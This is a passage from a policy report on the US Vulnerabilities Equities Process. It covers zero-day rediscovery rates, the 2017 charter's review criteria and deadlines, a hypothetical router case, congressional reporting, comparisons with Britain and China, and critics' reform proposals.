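| 21.9% | Reported flaws, Android | 39% | 71% | 92% |

A small difference in the yearly rate of rediscovery matters a great deal for a flaw kept secret for more than five years, as the NSA reportedly kept EternalBlue. The government would probably have such a flaw to itself for the whole period at a rate of 5.7 percent, but probably not at 15 percent.

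The risk also depends on how many flaws an agency holds. Each flaw may be unlikely to be found in a given year, but if the agency holds enough of them, other people will almost certainly find at least one. Suppose an agency holds 50, near the top of Healey's estimate for the US government. At 5.7 percent a year, it should expect other people to find about three of them annually. If the discoveries are independent, the chance that nobody finds any of the 50 in a year is only about 5 percent.

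The formula assumes a constant yearly rate. In RAND's data, 26 of 127 exploits became public in the first year, then 10 of the 96 that Ablon and Bogart could still follow, then 8 of 79. They treated the rate as roughly constant because the sample was too small to establish a trend. Atefi and colleagues studied thousands of flaws and found a clearer pattern, in which the chance of rediscovery fell quickly in the first days after a report and then leveled off. This suggests that a limited number of flaws are easy to find and many others can stay hidden for a long time. If the same is true of secret flaws, applying the first-year rate to every later year overstates the long-term risk of rediscovery. A flaw that has already stayed secret for three years is probably less likely to be found than a new one.

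The rate can also jump after a flaw becomes public. When researchers learned that Stuxnet, the worm that sabotaged Iran's nuclear program, had used a flaw in the handling of fonts, so many of them looked for similar flaws that they nearly eliminated the whole class. Exploit writers told Ablon and Bogart that people routinely search the same part of the code after a flaw is published. Of the private group's exploits, 24 used flaws very close to ones that had become public, and by 2016 other people had also found more than half of the 24. An agency could therefore lose several related flaws at once, which the calculation for 50 independent flaws does not account for.

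AI search could also change the rate, but none of the recent studies described here measures it per year. *HoF-Bench* (2026) tests whether AI models can find 95 real flaws that other AI systems had already discovered. The best model found 65 in four attempts, and ten models together found 84 when they had extra context. These results measure the share of a fixed list that models can find when set to look, but not how soon anyone would look in practice. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026), seven models searched without such a list, and their 248 findings came from 154 functions, or sections of code. Different models may have found the same flaw in a function, but a function can also contain several flaws.

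Even a reliable rediscovery rate would not be enough to decide whether to keep a flaw secret. Ablon and Bogart point out that a low rate can mean that flaws are very hard to find, which makes keeping one fairly safe. It can also mean that flaws are so plentiful that two people rarely find the same one, in which case fixing one protects users very little. Either explanation is a reason to keep the flaw secret. The argument against secrecy is that even a small chance of disaster may be too much, so a government should keep a flaw only when it is confident that nobody else will find it. How much risk is acceptable depends on how much damage the flaw could do, and a 6 percent risk is easier to accept for an obscure program than for Windows.

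### The flaws that governments hold

The overlap that matters most for the VEP is between the flaws the United States holds and those its adversaries hold. Ablon and Bogart wanted data from a second private group to stand in for an adversary but could not get it. They used public discoveries instead and called this a weak assumption. The overlap between two intelligence services might be higher than Ablon and Bogart's figures, because the services attack similar targets with similar methods, or it might be lower, because a service that already has a few ways into a product has little reason to look for more.

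A foreign service that finds a flaw is also unlikely to publish it or report it to the developer. Neither study would count such a find as a rediscovery, although it is the kind that should worry VEP reviewers most. Other governments may already have known about some of the 66 exploits that RAND classed as still secret.

The flaws that bug hunters rediscover may be a poor guide to those that attackers would. Atefi and colleagues could identify only 37 Chromium flaws and 18 Firefox flaws that attackers had used. Of the Chromium flaws, 71 percent were of high severity, compared with 45 percent of those that outside bug hunters reported. It is unclear whether severe flaws are easier or harder to rediscover. Atefi and colleagues found that people rediscovered critical flaws more often than most others. But in figures that the bug-reporting company Bugcrowd gave Herr and colleagues, 16.9 percent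 of flaws in the most serious category were rediscovered, compared with 28.1 percent in the next most serious.

In the July version of their paper, Herr and colleagues combined their rediscovery rates with the estimate by Healey's group of how many flaws the NSA held. They concluded that rediscovery of US secrets might account for up to a third of all zero-days detected in use each year. Herr and Schneier withdrew the claim within weeks. They wrote that the calculation was at best a thought experiment, because nobody outside the government knew what kinds of flaws the NSA kept.

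The Shadow Brokers leak is the only direct evidence in either study about flaws the NSA itself held. Herr and colleagues note that it included five serious ones, and that someone else's use of one before the leak led to a patch. That would be a rate of 20 percent, but over an unknown period, and nobody knows how the five compare with the rest of the agency's stock.

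## How the 2017 charter decides whether to keep or disclose a flaw

Under the charter that the United States Government adopted in November 2017, agencies weigh about two dozen questions before deciding whether to keep a flaw secret, including how likely someone else is to find it. The charter favors disclosure unless there is an overriding interest in using the flaw, but it does not define how large that interest has to be.

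In the White House's *Improving and Making the Vulnerability Equities Process Transparent is the Right Thing*, Rob Joyce, then the White House cybersecurity coordinator, wrote that disclosing every flaw would be "tantamount to unilateral disarmament", since criminals and hostile states would keep looking for flaws, and that he knew of no country that did it. Like Aitel and Tait, he also thought US disclosures were unlikely to close the holes that adversaries use, because the United States cannot see what they are finding. But that also leaves officials with no grounds for assuming that adversaries have found few of the same flaws.

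### What agencies have to submit

A flaw enters the process if it is newly discovered and not publicly known. As under the first policy, "newly discovered" means that the government learned of it after February 16, 2010. A flaw counts as publicly known once the vendor knows about it or information about it is publicly available. An agency can therefore use, without review by the board, a flaw that the vendor knows about but has not fixed.

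The charter also excludes from review several weaknesses that hackers often use, including badly configured devices, misuse of features that work as designed, and products that have no security features at all. Agencies must submit a programming mistake that lets a stranger skip a router's password check, but they don't have to submit a router that ships with the password "admin". They also don't have to submit flaws found in open, unclassified, government-funded research, but they must tell the secretariat about them.

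### Who decides

The Equities Review Board has representatives from ten departments and agencies:

- the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal spending and management
- the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI)
- the Treasury
- the State Department
- the Justice Department, including the FBI
- the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), including its cybersecurity center, now part of CISA, and the Secret Service
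- the Energy Department
- the Defense Department, including the NSA and Cyber Command, which conducts military operations in computer networks
- the Commerce Department
- the CIA

Each representative speaks for the head of the agency. The board meets monthly, or sooner for urgent cases. Other agencies may take part when they can show that a flaw affects them, but the secretariat notifies the agencies already in the process. The Department of Health and Human Services is not on the list, so it might not learn of a flaw in hospital equipment unless a member brought the department in.

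The NSA is the executive secretariat. It receives the submissions, passes them to the other agencies, arranges the discussions, keeps the records and writes the annual report. It is also one of the main parties to the disputes, since it submits flaws of its own and argues for keeping some of them.

The VEP director, a White House official, is responsible for making the process work. The charter gave this job to the cybersecurity coordinator "or an equivalent successor". The White House abolished the coordinator's post six months later, as Security Magazine's *White House Eliminates Security Council Cyber Adviser Role* (2018) reported. The charter does not specify which official counts as equivalent.

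### The four groups of criteria

The charter sorts the agencies' interests into four groups. Most of the questions concern defense.

| Group | What the agencies ask |
|---|---|
| Defense: the threat | Where and how widely do people use the product? How many products or versions have the flaw? Would attackers be likely to use it if they knew of it? |
| Defense: the flaw | What access does an attacker need first? Can the flaw do harm by itself? How likely are attackers to discover it or otherwise learn of it? |
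| Defense: the impact | How much do users rely on the product's security? How severe is the flaw, and what would an attacker gain? Could attackers work out the flaw from the patch and use it on unpatched systems? Would enough people install the patch to outweigh that harm? |
| Defense: remedies | Can users protect themselves by changing settings or following normal security practice? Would the vendor produce a patch that works? How many systems would still lack it after a year? Could defenders detect an attack? |
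| Intelligence, law enforcement and operations | Can the government use the flaw to collect intelligence or evidence, or to conduct cyber operations? How valuable is it now, and how valuable might it become? Does it help against high-priority targets, or protect troops or civilians? Is there another way to get the same result? Would disclosure reveal sources or methods? |
| Commerce | If people learned that the government knew of the flaw, how might that affect its relations with industry? |
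| International partnerships | If people learned that the government knew of the flaw, how might that affect its foreign relations? |

Unlike Daniel's nine questions, the charter's list can cover the risk of theft. One item is how likely attackers are to discover a flaw "or acquire knowledge of" it, which is broad enough to include a leak like the one that released EternalBlue.

Some of the defensive questions can favor keeping a flaw secret. If attackers can learn the flaw from the patch and few people install patches for that product, disclosure could leave users worse off for a time. The questions about commerce and foreign relations can also favor either choice. Telling the vendor reveals that the government knew about the flaw, but that revelation could do more damage if the government keeps the flaw secret and someone leaks this later.

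### From submission to decision

The charter sets short deadlines for the early steps and none for an appeal.

| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| An agency submits the flaw, with a list of affected products and a recommendation to disclose or restrict | As soon as practicable |
| The secretariat notifies the other agencies | 1 business day |
| Agencies say whether they have an equity and whether they agree with the recommendation | 5 business days |
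| If any object, experts from the agencies involved look for a consensus | 7 business days |
| The board decides by consensus or, failing that, by a vote | Next monthly meeting, or sooner |
| An agency that disputes the vote can take the case to the National Security Council's committees | None |
| If the decision is to disclose, the submitting agency tells the vendor | 7 business days, where possible |
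| If the decision is to restrict, the board reconsiders the case | Every year |

The charter uses "restrict" to mean keeping knowledge of the flaw within the government and sometimes its partners. The first deadline is the loosest because it doesn't set a fixed number of days for how long an agency can hold a flaw before telling anyone. The agency may need some of that time to confirm that the flaw is real.

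### A flaw in a router

Suppose analysts at the NSA find a flaw in a router that an American company sells to small offices. The flaw lets anyone who can reach the router's remote management page over the internet take control of the router and watch or redirect its traffic. Clinics, town halls, law firms and water utilities in the United States have about 600,000 of these routers. A foreign defense ministry has the same model in its regional offices.

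The NSA submits the flaw on Monday, March 3, and recommends restricting it. The secretariat, also at the NSA, notifies the other agencies by March 4, and they have until March 11 to respond. Their positions might look like this:

| Member | Likely position | Argument |
|---|---|---|
| Defense | Restrict | The NSA can read the ministry's traffic, and Cyber Command could use the flaw in a conflict |
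| CIA | Restrict | The ministry's offices are hard to reach by other means |
| ODNI | Restrict | The ministry is a high intelligence priority |
| Justice | Divided | The FBI could collect evidence from criminals who use the router, but it also has to help their victims |
| Homeland Security | Disclose | Clinics and water utilities depend on the router, and few of them could detect a break-in |
| Energy | Disclose | Small electricity companies use it to reach remote equipment |
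| Treasury | Disclose | So do local banks and credit unions |
| Commerce | Disclose | Foreign customers may abandon the manufacturer if they learn that Washington kept the flaw |
| State | Divided | Allied governments also use the router, but the intelligence helps American diplomats |
| OMB | Disclose | Federal field offices would have to pay for the damage |

The Defense Department has an internal disagreement to settle. The part of the NSA that protects military networks knows that defense contractors use the router, and it may want a patch as much as Homeland Security does. If the department presents a single view to the board, the other members may never hear this argument for a patch.

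Homeland Security can cite a joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and foreign partners, which found that attackers were increasingly using zero-days to get into company networks (NSA, 2024). Of the 15 flaws the advisory lists as most routinely exploited in 2023, attackers had first used 11 as zero-days. The NSA's intelligence staff could reply that this doesn't show that anyone else has found the flaw in this router.

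The experts have until March 20 to agree. They fail, and the case goes to the board's meeting on April 2.

### Why the arguments do not add up to one answer

Even the defensive side of the case depends on how far ahead the board looks. Suppose Homeland Security expects owners to patch 30 percent of the American routers within a year of disclosure and 80 percent within five years. Attackers can learn of the flaw by studying the patch, so 420,000 routers would still be exposed after one year and 120,000 after five.

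If the board keeps the flaw, all 600,000 routers stay unpatched, but attackers first have to find it for themselves. The average life of the exploits in the RAND study implies a yearly rediscovery rate of about 13.5 percent, or 52 percent over five years. Multiplying these chances by 600,000 gives the expected number of routers open to attackers who know of the flaw:

| | After 1 year | After 5 years |
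|---|---|---|
| Disclose | 420,000 | 120,000 |
| Keep secret | 81,000 | 312,000 |

Keeping the flaw secret looks safer over one year, but disclosing it looks safer over five. This calculation assumes that owners keep the same routers and that whoever finds the flaw uses it instead of reporting it. The charter does not set a time horizon. If the board looks only one year ahead at each annual review, it will get nearly the same figures every time and could keep the flaw secret for a decade, even though disclosing it at the start would have protected more people.

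The board would also have trouble getting the numbers. Katie Moussouris, a former security strategist at Microsoft, said in Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* that no reliable formula exists for this kind of risk. She said even Microsoft finds it hard to judge how many other companies have built a piece of its code into medical devices, banking machines or infrastructure. The router's manufacturer may know how many units it sold but not how many other brands use its software, and the government cannot ask without revealing that it has found a flaw.

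The benefit of keeping the flaw is the ministry's traffic, which the NSA might expect to produce 40 useful intelligence reports a year, one of which could warn of an attack on American troops. There is no common unit for comparing 40 reports with 81,000 exposed routers. The charter calls for objective methods as far as practical and names three factors to consider: how common the product is, how much people rely on it and how severe the flaw is. These factors help to estimate the damage from keeping a flaw, but not the value of the intelligence.

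The board has no common scale for weighing the agencies' concerns, so it has to rely on judgment and, when members disagree, on a vote. A vote shows how many agencies are on each side but not how much each stands to lose. The Treasury's moderate concern about credit unions counts as much as Homeland Security's alarm about water utilities. The default in favor of disclosure helps only when the arguments are close to balanced, and members may disagree about whether they are.

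### Between disclosure and secrecy

The charter lists several options for the board besides telling the manufacturer everything or telling nobody, and each would protect different people in the router case.

The government could give some users advice without revealing the flaw. For example, CISA might tell water utilities to turn off remote management on all office routers. That would protect the utilities that followed the advice, but not clinics with the same routers. If the advice became public, attackers could learn from it where to look.

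The board could limit how the government uses the flaw, for instance by allowing the NSA to use it only against the ministry. That would give victims fewer chances to catch a break-in and copy the technique, but an outsider could still find the flaw independently.

The government could also secretly warn other US agencies and allied governments so that they could replace their routers. Private users would remain exposed, and each additional person told could leak the secret. Finally, the government could inform the manufacturer by "indirect means". Zero Day points out that the charter does not explain this phrase. It could mean, for example, having another party report the flaw, so that the router would be patched without revealing that the NSA had found the flaw.

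Suppose the board votes to restrict the flaw and to allow its use only against the ministry. Homeland Security contests the decision, and the case goes to the National Security Council committees that settle other disputes between departments. They uphold the vote in May. The board will review the flaw again the following spring, and every year after that until it decides to disclose the flaw or the flaw becomes public or harmless. These reviews have led to disclosures. According to ODNI's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*, ten of the flaws the government disclosed in fiscal year 2023 were reconsidered from earlier years.

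The board can also act between annual reviews. According to Zero Day, if the government learns that criminals or a foreign adversary are using a flaw it has kept, the agencies must notify the secretariat, and the members have one business day to decide whether to disclose the flaw. Suppose CISA finds criminals using the router flaw on Monday, November 17. The board has until Tuesday to decide, and if it chooses disclosure, the NSA should tell the manufacturer by November 28, allowing for Thanksgiving. The manufacturer must then write a patch, and the owners must install it. This emergency procedure begins only after someone notices the attacks, so it can't protect the clinics before then.

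An agency that discloses a flaw to the vendor has to follow up. If the vendor refuses to fix it or moves too slowly for the risk, the government can take other steps to protect users. If the board had chosen disclosure at its April meeting, the NSA would have had until April 11 to report the flaw to the vendor, 39 days after submitting it for review. If no one had objected, the NSA could have reported it by March 20.

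### Flaws that skip the review

These steps would not have applied if an agreement with a private company or foreign government had covered the router flaw. The charter exempts such flaws, as well as some sensitive operations. A classified annex contains the details.

The exception for nondisclosure agreements is the hardest to reconcile with the purpose of the process. Suppose the NSA bought the router flaw from a broker and promised not to reveal it. According to Zero Day, a seller asks for such a promise when it wants to sell the same flaw to other customers. The agencies would then have good reason to think that someone else knew of the flaw or soon would, more so than if the NSA's own analysts had found it. The review exists to weigh that risk, but the agreement would keep the case from the board.

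A better argument for honoring the agreements is that if the government disclosed flaws it had promised to keep secret, sellers might refuse to deal with it and sell only to others. The United States would then lose both the use of a flaw and the knowledge that it existed. This argument would justify some confidential purchases, but it does not explain why the board could not review the terms before an agency signed them.

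Flaws shared by foreign partners raise a similar problem. The board reviews these flaws unless a memorandum of understanding restricts what the United States may do with them. An ally that found the router flaw could, before sharing it, ask the NSA to agree to keep it secret. If the NSA refused, the ally might stop sharing such discoveries, which would leave the routers no safer.

Each agency must keep a list of its excepted flaws, report them directly to the board's chair and tell the other members the total. For example, Homeland Security could learn that the NSA had 12 excepted flaws without learning that one of them was in a router used by water utilities.

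The charter leaves another gap even when no exception applies. The process begins when the government "obtains knowledge" of a flaw. An agency that rented a tool for breaking into the router, as the FBI did with the San Bernardino iPhone, would have nothing to submit if it didn't know which flaw the tool used.

### What the government has to report

The charter requires the secretariat to write an annual report on the process, with at least an unclassified summary. It allows but does not require the government to send the report to Congress. Joyce went further in his statement and promised a yearly report with figures to inform the public. He expected these reports to disprove claims of "massive stockpiles".

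Congress made reporting mandatory in December 2019. Under the U.S. Code's *Report on national security systems* and the provisions that follow it, the Director of National Intelligence must send the House and Senate intelligence committees a classified annual report with an unclassified appendix. A March 2022 amendment requires the director to publish the appendix.

| Figure for the previous year | Intelligence committees | Public |
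|---|---|---|
| Flaws submitted for review | Yes | No |
| Flaws disclosed to vendors or the public | Yes | Yes |
| Disclosed flaws known to have been patched | Yes | Yes |
| Flaws excepted from review, by category | Yes | No |

The committees can subtract the number of flaws disclosed from the number submitted to see roughly how many the government kept or had yet to decide on. The public gets only the number disclosed, so it cannot make this estimate. Neither group would learn much about the router from these figures. Its flaw would add one to the number submitted, and the law does not require the government to report how widely people use a product, how the agencies voted, whether anyone appealed or how long the government has kept a flaw.

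These reporting rules are the only part of the process that Congress has written into law. A president can change the rest without a vote, including the membership of the board and the default in favor of disclosure. The reporting rules would still apply, because they cover the 2017 charter "or any successor document". Under them, an intelligence agency has 30 days to report a significant change in how it decides whether to submit a flaw. Zero Day describes the law more broadly, as requiring notice to the committees when an administration changes the policy. But if the White House took Homeland Security off the board, the 30-day rule would not clearly require anyone to tell Congress.

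The charter is now under pressure to change because of the number of flaws as well as its own rules. In September, Healey and Daniel (2026) argued in *After the Flood* that the government must change how it decides which flaws to keep because AI will find so many. The board meets monthly, and each disputed case needs experts from several agencies. It can give the router flaw a full hearing, but it could not do the same for the hundreds of flaws that a single AI model can now find in one product.

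## What the process reported and what critics said, 2018 to 2025

When the White House released the charter in November 2017, Rob Joyce promised a yearly report with figures. Over the next seven years the public got one page, which Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon published in early 2025 after receiving it from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) near the end of the Biden administration.

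### The one published count

According to ODNI, the government disclosed 39 flaws to vendors or the public in fiscal year 2023, which ran from October 2022 to September 2023. Of these, 29 were new to the process, and the government had withheld the other ten after reviews in earlier years.

The law also requires ODNI to publish how many of the disclosed flaws are known to have been patched. ODNI reported this number as "unknown" because the intelligence agencies do not collect it. Yet under the charter, an agency that discloses a flaw should follow up when the vendor is slow to fix it. Individual agencies may track their own cases, but ODNI does not gather any results.

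Zero Day reported that ODNI was supposed to have produced such a page for every year since 2018 but had made only the one for 2023 available. Some of the gaps may exist because the U.S. Code lets the director skip the annual report to Congress if the process's own yearly report has already given Congress the same information. In that case, there may be no public page to release. ODNI does not appear to have published a page for any year after 2023.

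Officials had previously given percentages without totals. The NSA published the 91 percent figure in 2015, and *Auditing the Government's Vulnerability Stockpile* (Gaudion, 2024), a law professor's study of the process, reports that an NSA director testified that the government disclosed about 93 percent of the flaws it identified. The 2023 page gives a total but no percentage. The table shows how much the share disclosed could vary for the 29 new flaws, depending on how many the board reviewed.

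| New flaws reviewed (hypothetical) | Share disclosed | Kept or undecided |
|---|---|---|
| 31 | 94% | 2 |
| 60 | 48% | 31 |
| 100 | 29% | 71 |
| 300 | 10% | 271 |

The first row roughly matches the 93 percent in the testimony, but the published figure fits the other rows equally well.

Older figures suggest that disclosures had fallen. The leaked count for one year, probably 2015, implies about 98 disclosures, and the number for fiscal 2023 was 60 percent lower. The agencies may have found fewer flaws, bought more of them under agreements that exempted them from review, or kept a larger share secret. GCHQ, the NSA's British counterpart, announced that it had disclosed 20 flaws in the first quarter of 2016, as Schwartz and Knake noted. That is about half the American total for all of fiscal 2023.

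The government must have held at least ten reviewed flaws when the year began, since it gave up ten older ones that year. If it had kept only two a year from 2014 to 2022, it would have accumulated 18, and some of those would have become public or stopped working. It would then have given up more than half of what it had kept in a single year. The government more likely kept more than two in some years, or still had flaws from before 2014. Either would be compatible with Healey's estimate of fewer than ten a year.

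Nobody outside the government knows why it disclosed the ten flaws. Katie Moussouris, the former Microsoft strategist, told Zero Day that at each earlier review the members must have judged that the risk had not grown enough to stop using them. If criminals or foreign services had since found the flaws, that would be rare evidence of the rediscovery rate for flaws that a government holds. It would not be evidence of rediscovery if the agencies disclosed them because they no longer needed them. ODNI also did not say how serious the flaws were or how long the government had kept them, which could be one year or more than ten.

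A yearly count of disclosures would not show whether policy had changed. Healey told Zero Day that the 90 percent figure was one of the few places where a president could "set the dial" between defense and offense. Healey could imagine the Trump administration reversing the default, so that agencies kept flaws secret unless they had a reason to disclose them. If the next published count were 15, outsiders could not tell whether the administration had reversed the default or the agencies had found fewer flaws.

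### A process without a statute

On May 17, 2017, five days after WannaCry began to spread, members of both parties introduced a bill in the House and Senate to put the process into law. Under the U.S. Senate's *Protecting Our Ability to Counter Hacking Act of 2017* (2017), or PATCH Act, the Secretary of Homeland Security would have chaired the review board and told vendors about flaws chosen for disclosure. Federal agencies would have had to submit every flaw that was not publicly known, including those they had found before February 2010. The bill had no exception for flaws bought under nondisclosure agreements.

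The board would have weighed 11 considerations, most taken from Michael Daniel's nine questions. The additions included the risk to people in foreign countries and whether the vendor had a published policy for handling reports of flaws. Each year the board would have told seven congressional committees how many flaws it had reviewed, found fit to release and withheld, and it would have produced an unclassified version for the public. If that version had included the three numbers, anyone could have calculated the disclosure rate.

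Schwartz and Knake had already given the main reason for a firmer legal basis. The 2010 policy was an agreement among agencies, and they ignored it for four years without consequences. Fidler and Herr (2017), in *PATCH*, supported the bill but warned that detailed requirements could be too rigid, leading to worse decisions and making agencies less willing to cooperate, while loose ones could give agencies more freedom than they had in practice. They also noted that the bill did not weight its criteria, had no appeal process, and might not cover flaws known only to a contractor. The PATCH Act would have made the process harder to abandon and easier to measure, but it would not have settled how much exposure to accept in exchange for intelligence.

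Neither version of the bill left committee, but Gaudion thinks they may have helped persuade the White House to release the charter six months later. After other attempts failed, Congress enacted reporting requirements in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2020. Besides the annual figures, the act required a one-time, unclassified report naming the officials in each intelligence agency who decide whether a flaw must go to review. Gaudion found that this report had not become public. It also covered only the intelligence agencies, although other members of the board can find flaws too.

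### Bought flaws

Neither the charter nor the reporting law removed the exception for flaws bought under nondisclosure agreements. Gaudion argues that government purchases also sustain a dangerous market. She cites a February 2024 report in which Google's threat analysts attributed half of the known zero-day exploits against Google products and Android devices to commercial spyware vendors.

In *Everything You Know About the Vulnerability Equities Process Is Wrong*, Aitel and Tait (2016) saw the sellers as a useful part of the supply chain and expected new conditions to raise their prices or drive them to other buyers. The exclusive rights that Schwartz and Knake wanted agencies to obtain would cost more, because the seller could no longer split the price among several customers.

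The exception for "sensitive operations" is harder to assess. The public part of the charter does not define the term, and Gaudion asks whether the CIA, the FBI and the NSA all use it the same way. The intelligence committees receive the number of excluded flaws by category each year, so they could notice if one agency began to label far more of its flaws sensitive, but they could not tell from the number whether the labels were justified.

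### The NSA as secretariat

Schwartz and Knake wanted to move the secretariat from the NSA to the Department of Homeland Security. They acknowledged that the NSA's Information Assurance Directorate, which ran the secretariat, had long argued strongly for defense. But in 2016 the agency announced that it would merge the directorate with its intelligence-collecting arm. Even if the NSA handled cases fairly, they wrote, the appearance of a conflict of interest would raise doubts. Gaudion adds that the arrangement has deepened distrust among companies, which the government expects to report every flaw while it keeps some of the flaws it knows about secret.

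In *Vulnerabilities Equities Reform That Makes Everyone (And No One) Happy* (2016), Hennessey, a former NSA lawyer, defended the agency's role. She argued that in close cases, where a small influence might change the result, the NSA, the FBI and the Defense Department have "more complex equities and a deeper base of expertise." This is a good reason for the NSA to take part in close cases, but a weaker reason for it to do the administrative work, because another department could pass on notices and keep records while the NSA's experts still argued their case. Moving that work to another department, however, would not change anyone's vote.

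Gaudion's complaint about the membership may matter more. The departments of Transportation and Education, like Health and Human Services, have no permanent seat. Neither do the Federal Trade Commission and the Federal Communications Commission, which could represent consumers. She also thinks the criteria favor secrecy because commerce and foreign relations get one item each, while national security and law enforcement get many more. Her count understates the weight given to defense, which most of the charter's questions concern, but the departments best able to answer those questions for schools or railways may not take part in the review.

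### Who can check the decisions

A Wyden aide told Zero Day that even the classified reports do not allow proper oversight. The public does not know how many decisions are unanimous, how often offensive agencies outvote defensive ones or how many cases end in an appeal. EFF objected in 2016 that outsiders could not debate the process without shared data, and that democratic oversight had little chance if only people with top-secret clearances could take part.

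Some secrecy is unavoidable, since naming a flaw that the government has kept would make it useless. Schwartz and Knake accepted this but argued that totals and the average time the government keeps a flaw do not reveal how anyone found it. Aitel and Tait objected more strongly, calling any such process "a window into the US government's most sensitive operations." This is fair for a list of flaws but exaggerates what a yearly total reveals, since an adversary that learned the United States had kept 12 flaws would not know which products to inspect.

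Congress may also lack the means to check the process. According to Gaudion, several committees share responsibility for cyber operations, none has a full view of them, and few of their staff have technical training. She proposes that the inspector general of the intelligence community, an internal watchdog, audit the stockpile. Early drafts of the reporting law would have required the inspector general to review how the intelligence agencies take part in disclosure decisions, but Congress dropped the provision.

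Britain's equities process already has an outside inspector, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO). The process is run by GCHQ, which includes the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), a body that helps to defend British networks. According to IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Annual Report 2019*, a panel of technical experts from the intelligence agencies considers a flaw first, followed by an Equity Board, starting from the position that disclosure is in the national interest. The board's chair usually comes from the NCSC, whose chief executive leads a separate committee that checks whether the process is working. GCHQ reviews all decisions within 12 months, according to ITPro's *GCHQ opens up about concealing cyber threats from global community*.

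The Investigatory Powers Commissioner, an independent official who oversees British surveillance powers, began inspecting the process at the request of GCHQ's director. The commissioner's staff made two visits in 2019 and recommended changes to how GCHQ makes its decisions. Since December 8, 2022, the UK government's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner (Oversight Functions) Regulations 2022* (2022) have required the commissioner to keep the process under review, including by audit, inspection and investigation.

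| | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A board of ten departments and agencies, with appeals to the National Security Council | Boards led by GCHQ's defensive arm, with other departments as required |
| Who administers the process | NSA | GCHQ |
| Who oversees it | The congressional intelligence committees, which receive yearly counts | The Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who must inspect it |
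| What the public receives | By law, the number of flaws disclosed and patched each year; so far, one incomplete report | The commissioner's annual report, which the prime minister lays before Parliament |

Britain's decision-makers are a narrower group. The Cybersecurity Tech Accord, an alliance of technology companies, complained in its response, *The UK government publishes a vulnerability equities process*, that they came almost entirely from the intelligence agencies. Robert Hannigan, a former head of GCHQ, acknowledged in The Cipher Brief that other parts of government were less involved than in the United States.

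Ian Levy, then the NCSC's technical director, defended the arrangement in Infosecurity Magazine's *GCHQ Reveals Why Some Flaws Are Kept Secret*. He said that if the NCSC were separate from GCHQ, the intelligence agencies would still look for flaws, but the NCSC would see fewer of them and have less say. His argument also applies to the defensive staff at the NSA, although the American charter, unlike the British process, does not provide for an outside inspector.

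China has no comparable public procedure. Since September 2021, its rules have required companies that supply network products there to report flaws in those products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning of them, so the ministry can learn of a flaw before the company has a patch. The rules set no criteria for whether the state may use a reported flaw, and they do not require published statistics.

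### The case that reviews weaken intelligence work

Aitel and Tait thought the American process already went too far. They wrote that an agency needs about two years to put a new flaw to full use, and that a review that may end in disclosure makes that investment uncertain. Russia, China, Iran and North Korea do not accept this limit.

They most disliked the compromise of using a flaw briefly and then reporting it. A careful target records all its network traffic. Once a patch reveals the flaw, the target can search those records for signs that it was used and find the machines American spies entered. The agency may then lose the software it planted there as well as the flaw. Other governments can also study and copy the technique.

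Aitel and Tait saw little defensive benefit in disclosing a flaw, because the vendor fixes only one among many, hackers can look for another, and most intruders don't need zero-days at all. They said that properly judging hundreds of flaws a year would take "an expert staff of thousands." They suggested giving vendors hundreds of flaws at a time, which might force broader changes to the code. They also suggested basing decisions on strategic goals, for example by giving the Defense Department first claim on flaws in products common in Iran.

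Mailyn Fidler replied in Just Security's *The Vulnerability Equities Process Should Consider More than Intelligence Community Needs* that the process exists because secret flaws also endanger Americans, and that US law tries to balance Americans' interests against the need for intelligence. She argued that reviewing flaws in batches would mean less scrutiny of each, and that a stockpile of a few dozen might be too small for batches. She added that bulk reports would not help a company that lacked the staff to write patches.

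Fidler's evidence that others find the same flaws was weaker. She first cited a Windows flaw used in Stuxnet. Aitel (2016) answered in *The Tech Does Not Support the VEP* that it appeared in a version of the worm compiled after Microsoft had patched the flaw. Fidler corrected her article and substituted another Stuxnet flaw, which researchers had found in use in June 2010, before a patch existed. But the malware they found was Stuxnet itself, so the discovery is poor evidence that anyone else had the flaw. The measurements by Ablon and Bogart and by Herr and colleagues are better evidence and suggest that outsiders find a substantial share of secret flaws within a few years.

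WannaCry also bears on the claim that disclosing one flaw achieves little. It spread through a single flaw that the NSA had kept secret, nine months after Aitel and Tait wrote. They accepted that an agency should warn the vendor if it suspects a leak. The NSA did so, but its warning left users little time to patch.

Their point that most intruders do not need zero-days is weaker now because many of the most exploited flaws of 2023 began as zero-days, although attackers probably hit many of the victims after a patch existed. The argument about exposed operations has held up better. If American agencies had used any of the ten older flaws disclosed in 2023, it would apply to those. The government may have judged the exposure acceptable, or it may have had little choice because someone else was already using the flaws.

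### What became of the 2016 reform proposals

Schwartz and Knake made ten recommendations, seven for an executive order and three for Congress. The charter and the reporting law carried out some of them.

| Recommendation | Outcome by the end of 2025 |
|---|---|
| Issue an executive order that binds all agencies | Not adopted; the charter is a policy |
| Publish the criteria for keeping or disclosing a flaw | Adopted in 2017 |
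| Define who takes part and who decides | Adopted, apart from details in a classified annex |
| Review kept flaws periodically and disclose them once they have served their purpose | Partly adopted; the board reviews them every year, but the charter has no such trigger for disclosure |
| Forbid nondisclosure agreements with sellers | Not adopted |
| Move the secretariat to Homeland Security | Not adopted |
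| Publish yearly totals of flaws found, disclosed and kept, and the average time before disclosure | Partly adopted; the law makes only the number disclosed and the number patched public |
| Widen oversight to the committees for law enforcement, intelligence and offensive operations | Partly adopted; only the intelligence committees receive the reports |
| Require audits by inspectors general and the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board | Not adopted |
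| Pay for more research into flaws, so that agencies can replace those they disclose | No public evidence of a program for this purpose |

The government adopted most of the proposals to explain its procedure, but not those that would have let someone else check or control it. The proposed executive order might have made less difference than the proposed audits, since a later president could revoke an order as easily as a policy. An auditor could have determined whether agencies were submitting all the flaws they should.

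Schwartz and Knake's last recommendation was meant to ease the trade-off between keeping a flaw and disclosing it. They wanted agencies to start looking for a replacement as soon as the board decided to keep a flaw. The agency could then disclose the first flaw and use the second, and each round would leave one fewer flaw for others to find. Aitel and Tait doubted that more funding would make this possible. They wrote that few people could turn a flaw into a reliable exploit, and that nearly all of them worked for intelligence agencies or a few companies. That was a strong objection in 2016, but by the spring of 2026 AI models could do much of the same work.

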